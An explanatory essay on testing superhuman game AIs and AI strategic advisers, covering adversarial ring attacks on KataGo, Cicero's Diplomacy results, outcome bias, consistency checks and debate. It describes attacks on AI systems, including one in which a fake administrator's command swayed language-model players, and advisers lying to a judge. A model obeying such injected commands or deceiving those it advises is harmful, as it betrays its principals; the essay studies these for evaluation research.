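A player captures a group of stones in Go by filling every empty point next to it. The new attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

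The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. An equilibrium player taking each colour half the time would score at least 50 per cent against anyone, so KataGo was close to as exploitable as a player can be. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it was not beating KataGo through general skill at Go.

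People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes him as a strong amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, whereas Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start himself to beat KataGo by ordinary play.

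*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five strong programs besides KataGo that are vulnerable to ring attacks: ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not practised on, winning only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Human players, who could adapt the attack to a new opponent, beat both programs.

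### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 search steps per move. Further testing showed that the repair was incomplete.

But a fair test of a repair needs an attacker that has trained against the repaired program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued the attack on newer versions of KataGo and tried their own defence, in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The table shows how new attackers did. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 search steps per move, so KataGo was well above it in every row.

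| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, by the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

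Wang and colleagues reported the May 2023 result, and Tseng and colleagues reported the others. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. This flaw does not involve rings, so fixing the ring problem would not have made KataGo safe.

After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the attackers it had trained against. The separately trained attacker still learned to beat it, using less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender. Its rings pose much the same problem to a person as the earlier ones, and a novice can learn to defend against them. The program seems to have learned the particular shapes it saw rather than the general idea.

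The repairs did increase the training attackers needed for each gain in win rate, and attackers won less often when the defender searched more. Wang and colleagues think that training KataGo much more against such attacks might eventually make it impractical to exploit, but no one has shown that it would.

Another possible cause was the type of neural network. The programs that Wang and colleagues attacked used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and may miss a ring that stretches across it. A transformer can relate distant points directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level Go program built on a transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn how rings differ from other groups.

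*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result from mixing the two types of network. The researchers started 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The original attacker beat their convolutional program in 70 per cent of these games and the mixed one in 24 per cent. The mixed program was clearly better at handling rings, but this test used the original attacker. Several KataGo defences had also done well against that attacker before a new one beat them.

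KataGo's public training run had moved to transformers by September 2026. The three studies tested only older networks, so they do not show whether the current program is still vulnerable.

### Was "superhuman" wrong?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the strongest Go programs are not superhuman because strong human players can beat them. Part of this argument is hard to rebut. The attack uses only legal moves, and a tester can't exclude an opponent after the fact because the wins look strange. Pelrine would have been the favourite in a match for money against the 2022 version of KataGo.

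The other reading, which I think is closer to the truth, is that the claim was true for normal opponents but did not cover hostile ones. Top professionals lose to KataGo at ordinary Go, and the discovery of the ring attack did not make them any better at the ordinary game. In nearly every position, KataGo is still more reliable than a professional at judging which of two moves is stronger.

The comparison with people is also slightly unfair to the program, because nobody can train an opponent against thousands of identical, unchanging copies of a human champion. A champion who lost a large ring in one game would probably watch for it in the next, but a fixed program can't learn from the loss.

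But the original evidence could not distinguish the two readings, because normal opponents almost never create the positions that would tell them apart. Anyone claiming superhuman play therefore needs to say whether people have seriously tried to break the program, and with how much access and computing power. Without that information, the claim describes average strength and gives no assurance to someone whose opponents will look for weaknesses.

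In Go, Wang and colleagues could search for this flaw with little at stake, because they could copy KataGo, play it as often as they liked and lose almost every early game, using up only computing time. The program had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but they knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. Training the ring attacker took about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, or roughly three weeks on a hundred of them, which was 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The passing trick took 20 processor-days.

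Newer methods may further reduce the computation needed for the search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one called MADRID, which looks for situations that a program handles badly and doesn't require training a new opponent.

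## Diplomacy: seven players, negotiation and a human-level result

Researchers found KataGo's flaw by building one opponent to look for it. Diplomacy is the hardest of the four games to test because each player faces six opponents at once, and the result depends partly on how those six treat each other. Meta's Cicero, the best-known Diplomacy program, did well against people in 2022, but its developers claimed only human-level play.

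### The rules that matter for measurement

Each player controls one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Everyone starts with three or four centres and one military unit for each. The game has no dice or cards.

All units are equally strong, so one army attacking another fails. An attack supported by a second unit beats a lone defender, and the second unit can belong to another player. A player therefore usually needs help to advance, and has to ask for it in the private negotiations before each turn. An ally can promise support and attack instead, and because everyone submits orders at once, the victim finds out too late to respond.

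An outright winner scores 100 per cent and everyone else scores zero. Most games end earlier, either by agreement or on a fixed date. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the two most common ways to score such games. One divides the win equally among the survivors. The other, which Cicero's games used, is called sum of squares:

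score = (own centres)² / (sum of every player's centres²)

The table applies both to an invented final position.

| Centres held | Sum of squares | Equal shares among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.0% | 16.7% |
| 8 | 26.9% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Under sum of squares, the leader gains by taking an eleventh centre from a weak ally, but under equal shares it gains nothing unless the ally loses all its centres. A program strong under one system may therefore be weaker under the other, so anyone making a claim about its strength has to name the scoring system. Under both, the seven scores add up to 100 per cent, so equally good players average one-seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

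### Why the other six players matter

A weak opponent in chess helps only the person playing them, but in Diplomacy nearby players take a weak player's centres, and a player who trusts too easily can let another player win.

Simulations with Cicero show how large this effect can be. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, put one version of a program at a table with six copies of another and played 280 games for each combination. Against six copies of a program that imitated human players, Cicero scored 32 per cent, and a version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50 per cent. Against six copies of the ordinary Cicero, that version scored only 15.7 per cent, slightly more than an equal one-seventh share.

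The imitators had learned from human games in which friendly players exchange many messages, so they treated a large number of messages as a sign of friendship. What the messages said made little difference. A tester who used only imitators would have greatly overestimated the value of sending more messages.

Self-play has a related problem, because players who cooperate need shared conventions. When a phone call drops, for example, the convention could be that the original caller calls back or that the other person does. Either works if both people follow it, but if they follow different conventions, both will call or both will wait. A program that practises only with itself can settle on a convention that works among its copies but fails with people. More self-play doesn't fix this, because those games don't show the program which convention people use.

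DORA, Meta's self-play program, had this problem. It mastered two-player Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people. Experts who reviewed its seven-player games found that it attacked its only ally and failed to expect revenge. Separately trained programs can also be incompatible with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues note that two equally well-trained programs can each look very weak when all the other players are copies of the other program.

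Meta's solution was to keep self-play close to human play. The program first learns to predict how often people would choose each move. It then adjusts those frequencies with a rule that, in simplified form, is:

chance of a move ∝ (how often people play it) × e^(expected score / λ)

The constant λ sets how closely play follows human habits. Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B is worth 5 percentage points more. With λ at 0.1, the chance of B rises only to about 15 per cent. With λ at 0.01, it rises to 94 per cent. Meta's programs use higher values to predict other players, which keeps the predictions close to human play, and a lower one to choose their own moves, which lets them play somewhat better.

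### Cicero's 40 games

Cicero combines this kind of planning with a language model that Meta trained on nearly 13 million messages from online games. The planner predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversations, and chooses a move for Cicero and a desired move for the player Cicero is messaging. The language model then writes a message that fits both moves, and filters remove messages that make no sense or would give away too much.

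Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 different people. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games lasted up to two hours. Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, more than double the human average of 12.4 per cent.

The scores in each game total 100 per cent, so the human average adds no information to Cicero's. If Cicero averages 25.8 per cent, its six opponents must average (100 − 25.8) / 6 = 12.4 per cent. It is fairer to compare Cicero with an equal share, 14.3 per cent, and its score was 1.8 times that.

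Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It was tenth of 83 in the full list published by Brown and colleagues. Six of the nine people above it had played only once, so their scores are weak evidence of skill. But the one person who finished ahead of it among the 19 had an average score of 35 per cent over 11 games.

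Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, which was part of the league. The organisers ranked players by the average of their best three games, so one or two bad results had little effect on the ranking, and the win adds only slightly to the evidence.

These results show strong human-level play in fast games, but not that Cicero was better than the best players. Meta entered it in an existing league instead of inviting champions, and at least one person in that league had a higher average over a fair number of games.

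The short turns probably helped Cicero. A person had five minutes to divide among six conversations, whereas Cicero had a separate machine for each conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that when Cicero contradicted itself, as it sometimes did, players overlooked the mistakes partly because they were in a hurry. The researchers acknowledge that longer negotiations could be harder for the program.

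The players also didn't know that one of their opponents was a program, and Meta told them only after the research had finished. This secrecy was reasonable because, as Brown and colleagues report, some people in earlier games without messages had tried to identify the program in order to attack it. Only one player voiced a suspicion about Cicero, in a chat after a game. The 25.8 per cent is therefore Cicero's score when people take it for a person.

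### Diplodocus came first, but not by enough

Diplodocus, another Meta program from 2022, plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. Players can signal their intentions only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of it in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program. The people knew a program was playing but not which player it was. The table shows selected results among the 43 participants with at least five games. The margins are one standard error.

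| Participant | Elo rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| Another person | 5 | 22% ± 3% | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

Diplodocus came closer than Cicero to showing superhuman play, because no regular player finished above it. Only two people had higher averages, and one had played two games and the other just one.

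Diplodocus-High finished 2 percentage points ahead of the best-ranked person, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 points, so the margin is far too small to establish superiority. If the true gap were 2 points, each would need to play about 1,200 games for it to become statistically significant. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus outperforms the best humans. Its result wasn't even clearly different from that of BRBot, a simpler program trained against imitations of human players.

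A standard error of 4 points over 50 games implies that a single game's score has a standard deviation of about 28 points. If Cicero's scores varied as much, its results over 40 games are consistent with a true average anywhere from about 17 to 35 per cent. Its true average is probably above an equal share, but 40 games are too few to tell whether Cicero or the person who averaged 35 per cent was stronger.

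The Diplodocus tournament was imperfect too. Meta paid players by the hour because prizes might have encouraged them to cheat by secretly teaming up, but this gave them less reason to try hard than a bonus for each win would have. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

Meta asked three experts to review games by four programs without knowing which was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, which supports the ranking. But one called Diplodocus-Low's play exceptional, while another called it very weak. Some disagreement was likely because each had seen only seven of its games, and not the same seven, but their opinions still could not have replaced the score.

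### Tactics or communication?

Cicero could have done well because it negotiated well or because it gave good orders. Its league score can't distinguish the two.

Early on, the blogger Zvi judged from one sample game that Cicero's tactics were mediocre and its strategy poor. One of Cicero's developers replied that expert players generally found the tactics extremely strong but thought the dialogue could be better. Later tests mostly support the developer's account.

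In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) first had Cicero play itself in 180 games. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages, which were normal, only about moves, or random ones from old games, depending on the game. Copies sending the most useful kind gained about 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. The starting position mattered far more than the content of the messages, so a fair test has to rotate the powers or correct for them.

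Communication still had some value. In simulations by Brown and colleagues, a Cicero that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5 per cent against six normal copies, about 4 points below an equal share. They also compared the orders Cicero gave in its league games with those it would have given before any conversation. Talking raised the number of support moves it successfully coordinated with other players from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for the human players.

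Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games between Cicero and people they recruited from Diplomacy forums. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. One of the copies won in 20 of the 24 games, which the researchers take as a strong sign of superhuman strategy.

That goes further than the evidence. Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have been expected to win about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. The chance of their winning at least 20 would then have been about 1 per cent, so Cicero was probably stronger than its opponents. Some of these opponents were top players, but 24 fast games with several copies of the program at each table can't show that it was stronger than the best.

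To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating. They counted persuasion as successful if a player then adopted a move that someone else had suggested and that wasn't in the original plan. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent. Software detected these cases, and about four-fifths of the ones it reported were correct.

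Unlike the players in Cicero's league, these players knew that programs were taking part, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents were Cicero. They labelled about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to other people. They also suspected a lie in 14.4 per cent of the messages from Cicero, twice the rate for messages from people, although Cicero seems to have broken its commitments less often than they did.

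Cicero's lower success at persuasion may therefore reflect distrust of programs as well as the quality of its messages. A tester could separate the two by giving players the same messages but telling some that a person wrote them and others that a program did.

Communication does seem to matter among people. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label messages from human games. All eight tactics they studied, including reasoning, apologies and building rapport, correlated positively with gains in supply centres. The strongest correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. But success may partly cause the communication, because players who are doing well have more to discuss and more people who want to talk to them.

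### Language models since Cicero

General-purpose LLMs can now play full games of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. Between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders were invalid.

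When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small to play more aggressively, its wins rose from 3 games out of 10 to 9. In a separate experiment on persuasion, one power had to win over six hostile neighbours, all played by another small model, Mistral-Small. The most effective method was a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey, which shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the best honest or dishonest argument. A human player would almost certainly ignore such a message, so success against small models is poor evidence of skill at negotiating with people.

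Other recent tests also lack human opponents. *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (Every, 2025) describes a contest between leading LLMs. *DipLLM* (2025) presents a model trained specifically for the version without messages and tests it against six copies of other programs, including Cicero. LLMs do not appear to have played Diplomacy against strong human players in any result published in 2025 or 2026.

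Most of the models in these tests date from 2025, so current ones are probably considerably better. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on newly generated card games, partly because models may have seen well-known games in training. But those games have two players and no alliances, so the results don't show how well the models would negotiate with six people.

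### What a superhuman test would require

Diplomacy keeps some of the advantages of a closed game. Anyone can count the supply centres at the end, and anyone with a copy of the program can organise more games. But a test against the best players would take a lot of their time. If a program's true average score against six of them were 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28 points per game, it would need about 190 games for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Even at two hours a game, that is nearly 2,300 hours of the experts' time. If each turn lasted a day, a single game of the length Cicero played would take more than two weeks.

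A significant result would show that the program was better than the average of those six players but, as with Pluribus at a six-player poker table, not that it was better than each of them. The result would also apply only to that format and scoring system, because a program that benefits from five-minute turns might do worse with a day to negotiate.

The organisers would also have to decide whether to tell the players which opponent was the program. In chess, Go and Stratego, telling them makes the test stricter, because they can study the program and look for weaknesses. In Diplomacy, they might also distrust the program or join forces against it, and even an excellent player can lose to six opponents who attack together. Keeping the program's identity secret avoids this problem, but then the players cannot prepare to face the program. A program that will negotiate openly as a program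 needs to pass the test in which players know its identity.

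## Judging a strategic decision that is taken once

Testing a Diplomacy program against top players would take thousands of hours, but organisers could do it because they can always start a new game. A company that buys its main rival, or a government that goes to war, can't repeat the decision, and it makes few others of that size.

### How many decisions a test needs

Imagine that half of all major strategic decisions succeed, and that a new adviser raises the rate to 55 per cent. Most companies would pay a lot for that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a success rate of p with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, a tester needs about this many independent decisions:

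n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The table converts the answer into years for a client who takes four major decisions a year.

| Adviser's true success rate | Decisions needed | Years at four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 195 |
| 60% | 194 | 48 |
| 70% | 47 | 12 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |

Small edges therefore can't be detected at this pace, but very large ones might be. An adviser who succeeded four times out of five, when others succeed half the time, would probably stand out within five years.

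Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on knowing that the human success rate is 50 per cent. In chess, two equal players who alternate colours must each score half the points on average, but nobody knows how often the best human strategist would have succeeded with the same decisions. If the tester has to measure the human rate from a separate set of decisions, telling 55 per cent from 50 takes about 1,565 decisions for the human and as many for the machine. Telling 80 per cent from 50 takes 39 each, or nearly ten years.

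The calculation also counts every success and every failure equally, although one disastrous acquisition can cost more than nine good ones earn. Measuring the money gained or lost would fix that, but if a few huge results dominate the total, estimating the average may require an even larger sample.

### The missing counterfactual

The counterfactual is what would have happened had the decision-maker chosen differently. In chess, an analyst can find this out by returning to the position, trying another move, and having two copies of an engine finish the game from there, a thousand times if necessary. If the original move scores 62 per cent and the alternative 55, the original was better by 7 percentage points, at least for players of that strength. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) points out that nobody can judge a move from the current board alone. Its method for explaining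 an engine's choice therefore compares two moves and identifies what becomes true after one but not after the other.

Nobody can observe how a company would have done without a merger, so the merger's effect has to be estimated. A merger followed by a 10 per cent fall in profits over three years was a success if profits would otherwise have fallen by 25 per cent, and a failure if they would have risen by 5 per cent. Analysts can estimate what would have happened from similar companies that didn't merge, but the comparison can mislead because companies often merge for reasons that also affect their profits, such as a shrinking market. Wars are even harder to judge, because there are few similar cases and the enemy reacts to whatever the government does.

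This problem is less serious over a long series of games. Nobody needs to know what would otherwise have happened after each of Libratus's bets, because good and bad luck mostly cancelled out over 120,000 hands. The counterfactual matters most when judging a single decision, and poker's method of correcting for luck can't supply it.

### Judging a decision by its result

When a decision is taken once and no one can see what the alternatives would have led to, people tend to judge it by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people do this even when the outcome gives them no new information. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8 per cent of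 patients. The physician knew the same things in both versions of the case, but the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Each student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their first rating, so the study may have understated the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people who each saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The 44 participants who said that a judge should not consider the outcome showed the same bias, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96.

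Professionals also judge decisions by their outcomes, even with their own results at stake. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examined how basketball coaches change their strategy between games. Coaches can learn almost nothing more about a team from a one-point loss than from a one-point win, yet they were 17 per cent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. BYU News reports that these hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

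Results should sometimes count. Baron and Hershey accept that a result can be informative when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that results can teach people about the odds over a sequence of similar decisions. But one result carries very little information. If good strategists succeed 55 per cent of the time and poor ones 45 per cent, and the two are equally common, a single success raises the chance that a strategist is good from 50 to 55 per cent.

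### Move 37

Experts can instead judge the decision itself and ignore its result, but they can misjudge it. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move was so unusual that its developers put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, which didn't require anyone to agree with the move.

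The win doesn't prove that the move was good, either. AlphaGo won three other games in that match and might have won this one with an ordinary move. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, calls the move decisive because the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. That is plausible, but he said it knowing who had won. AlphaGo played another odd move early in the fifth game and won that game too, yet Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) left open whether the move was a mistake or a creative new idea. Strong engines could settle whether each move was good by playing out the alternatives.

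A company board that receives an equally strange plan is in the same position as the commentators, except that it will have no final score to check its first impression against. It may reject a good plan because it looks wrong, or accept a bad one because it looks familiar.

Asking the adviser for its reasons is of limited help, because a fluent explanation does not establish that a decision is sound. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) tested explanations of chess moves on language models. Explanations that used recognisable chess ideas were not reliably more accurate, and even a random but plausible explanation could make a model less likely to choose the correct move. People may react differently to such explanations.

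### Dated predictions and small trials

If neither the result nor the reasoning shows whether a decision was good, a tester can look for other evidence, and the easiest to collect is a list of dated predictions. The tester could require an adviser who recommends a merger to state in advance how likely it is that fewer than 5 per cent of customers will leave within six months, or that the two sales teams will share one system by the end of the year. A single decision might produce 20 such predictions, and most could be checked long before the final result is known. Writing them down also prevents people from later convincing themselves that they had expected whatever happened.

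Predictions like these can expose an adviser who misunderstands the business or is far too confident. But they provide less evidence than the same number of independent predictions, because one bad surprise can make many of them wrong at once. If the correlation between every pair is 0.3, the formula used earlier for linked games shows that 20 predictions provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. An adviser can also improve its record by choosing easy questions, so someone else should set them.

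The more serious gap is that the predictions cover only the plan the company adopted. An adviser could forecast a merger's consequences perfectly and still have missed a better option. Forecasting has its own scoring methods, but it is only one part of strategic skill.

A small trial comes closer to showing what would have happened under the other choice. A retailer considering a new pricing policy can try it in ten cities, keep the old policy in ten others and compare sales. Randomised trials in public policy use the same logic, and with enough cities the comparison can detect even a modest effect.

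But a trial tests only a small version of the decision. Competitors may ignore a price cut in ten cities but match a national one. A trial also gives them advance notice, and six months of sales data are little help in predicting an effect that takes five years to appear. Some decisions can't be tried on a small scale. A company can't acquire a tenth of a rival to see how the full merger would go, and a limited attack meant to test how a war would go may start that war.

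### Consistency checks

You can sometimes show that an adviser is wrong without knowing the right answer. Someone who gives a team a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the group stage has made at least one mistake, because a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). The tester finds questions whose true answers must be related in a certain way, and looks for cases where the system's answers violate that relation.

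Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where they could be sure that the system was stronger than they were. The engine Leela Chess Zero gives each position a value from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The researchers rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions without pawns, which does not change who is winning. The engine's value changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or about 180.

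They also compared the engine's evaluation of a position before and after its own recommended move, which should be about the same. In one position from a master game, the engine gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could force checkmate.

A novice can recognise errors like these, which makes the method attractive for judging a player stronger than the judge. But the errors are hard to find. When the engine searched eight times as many continuations, the number of errors fell to between a third and a seventh of the original number. A program designed to search for errors found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

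Fluri and colleagues then asked two language models about future events. The table shows how often the answers broke each rule by a wide margin.

| Check | What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A record running time never gets slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
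| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

These models date from 2023, and current ones are probably much more consistent. A more lasting lesson is that training a system to pass the known checks may not make it more consistent in general. Instructing GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut its negation failures from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its paraphrasing failures rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

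Consistency is also different from being right. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question passes the negation, paraphrasing and Bayes checks perfectly but is useless. Leela fails some checks and would still beat any human at chess. A failed check therefore proves only that an answer is wrong, and a long run of passes proves little. Fluri and colleagues add a problem specific to advice: a recommendation can change the outcome it is about. If a client cancels a project because the adviser expects it to fail, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

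Business advice can fail a consistency check too. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) had seven leading models choose between pairs of opposing strategies, such as offering a distinctive product or competing on cost. They then tested ChatGPT in over 15,000 trials that varied the wording and over 15,000 more that varied the company. Reversing the order of the two options made its usual answer 19 per cent less likely. The order carries no information about the company, so at least some of that advice was wrong.

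Romasanta and colleagues' main finding was that the models nearly always preferred the same fashionable strategies. Describing the company in detail shifted ChatGPT's answers by only 11 per cent on average. The researchers treat an even split as neutral and the preference as a bias, but a strong preference for offering something distinctive may be right if that is the best strategy for most companies. The answers still look suspicious because they depended so little on the company. Proving them wrong would require knowing the best strategy for each company, which is the original problem.

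### Advisers who disagree

A judge who can't evaluate a plan may still be able to follow an argument about it. If two Go engines rate a move differently, we can settle the question by having them play the game to the end. We can't settle an argument about a merger this way, so the judge has to decide which side was more convincing.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how well debate works on factual questions about science and technology. They chose topics that few people know much about and gave judges two statements, one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite sides, with three short turns each. The accuracy of human judges rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When the judges heard from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either statement, their accuracy didn't improve.

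That is a real gain from a low start, but tossing a coin would give 50 per cent. The published percentages imply about 92 judges, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for their accuracy after the debate is 47 to 67 per cent. Groups did better, reaching 65.3 per cent with a weighted vote. When weaker AI models replaced the people as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that fall was not quite statistically significant.

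Chess allows a more demanding test, because the judge has to act on the advice and the game shows whether it worked. *Deception Chess* describes an informal game in which a weak player, Alex, played a computer with advice from three stronger players. One adviser was honest and the other two were trying to make Alex lose. By the organiser's rough ratings, Alex was about 400 points below the computer and could have expected to score about 9 per cent of the available points without help.

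Alex won, but was 70 per cent confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given mostly good advice to build trust, planning to betray Alex later, but the computer's position collapsed before he could. He once invented a danger to Alex's queen to discredit a move that the honest adviser supported. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie saved Alex from a serious error.

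Alex found it easier to recognise a good move than to think of one, which is encouraging for anyone who has to judge expert advice, but the gap in skill was modest. In a second game, a newcomer to chess had three much stronger advisers. The newcomer lost after running short of time and following a lying adviser's suggestion to capture a rook, which the honest adviser protested was a terrible blunder. The honest adviser had struggled to justify moves to someone who could follow only a move or two ahead.

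Two games can't establish how often people choose the right adviser. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed getting a large enough sample by training four programs together: a player, an opponent, a helpful adviser and a harmful one. The player would choose a move before hearing any advice and could change it afterwards, so that the advisers' influence could be measured. The programs could play thousands of games, but people might respond to bad advice differently than programs do.

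Other experiments suggest that honest advisers do not always gain the most influence. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021), an adviser who misled people when they were ignoring him gained more influence than an honest rival. Inexperienced clients may be most at risk from bad advice. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), a program offered suggestions to 41 Diplomacy players during their games, and novices accepted them more often than veterans. This may have been sensible because novices had more to gain, but they were also less able to notice bad advice.

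Rival advisers are therefore most useful when one of them can point to something the client can check, such as a missing cost or a false claim about a competitor. They are much less useful when the dispute depends on judgement, and they do not help the client catch a mistake they both make.

### One adviser, thousands of decisions

The figure of 195 years assumes one strategist who takes four decisions a year, but an AI adviser can work for many clients at once. If 1,000 companies each used an identical copy for four major decisions a year, the adviser would take part in 4,000 decisions annually and reach the required 780 in about ten weeks.

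The developer could estimate how companies would have done, on average, without the adviser by offering it to a random half of those that apply and comparing them with the rest, who would continue to rely on people. The comparison could show whether the adviser's clients did better overall, though not whether a particular merger had been wise.

The results would still take as long to arrive as they do now, which is inconvenient but far better than waiting two centuries. If it takes three years to tell whether a merger succeeded, the developer will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

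A more serious objection is that copies of one adviser tend to make the same mistakes. If every copy underestimates the risk of a recession, 1,000 clients will expand at the wrong moment, and the developer will have seen the same error 1,000 times. The formula for linked games shows how quickly this reduces the effective sample size.

| Correlation between any two decisions | What 4,000 decisions are worth |
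|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 98 |
| 0.05 | 20 |

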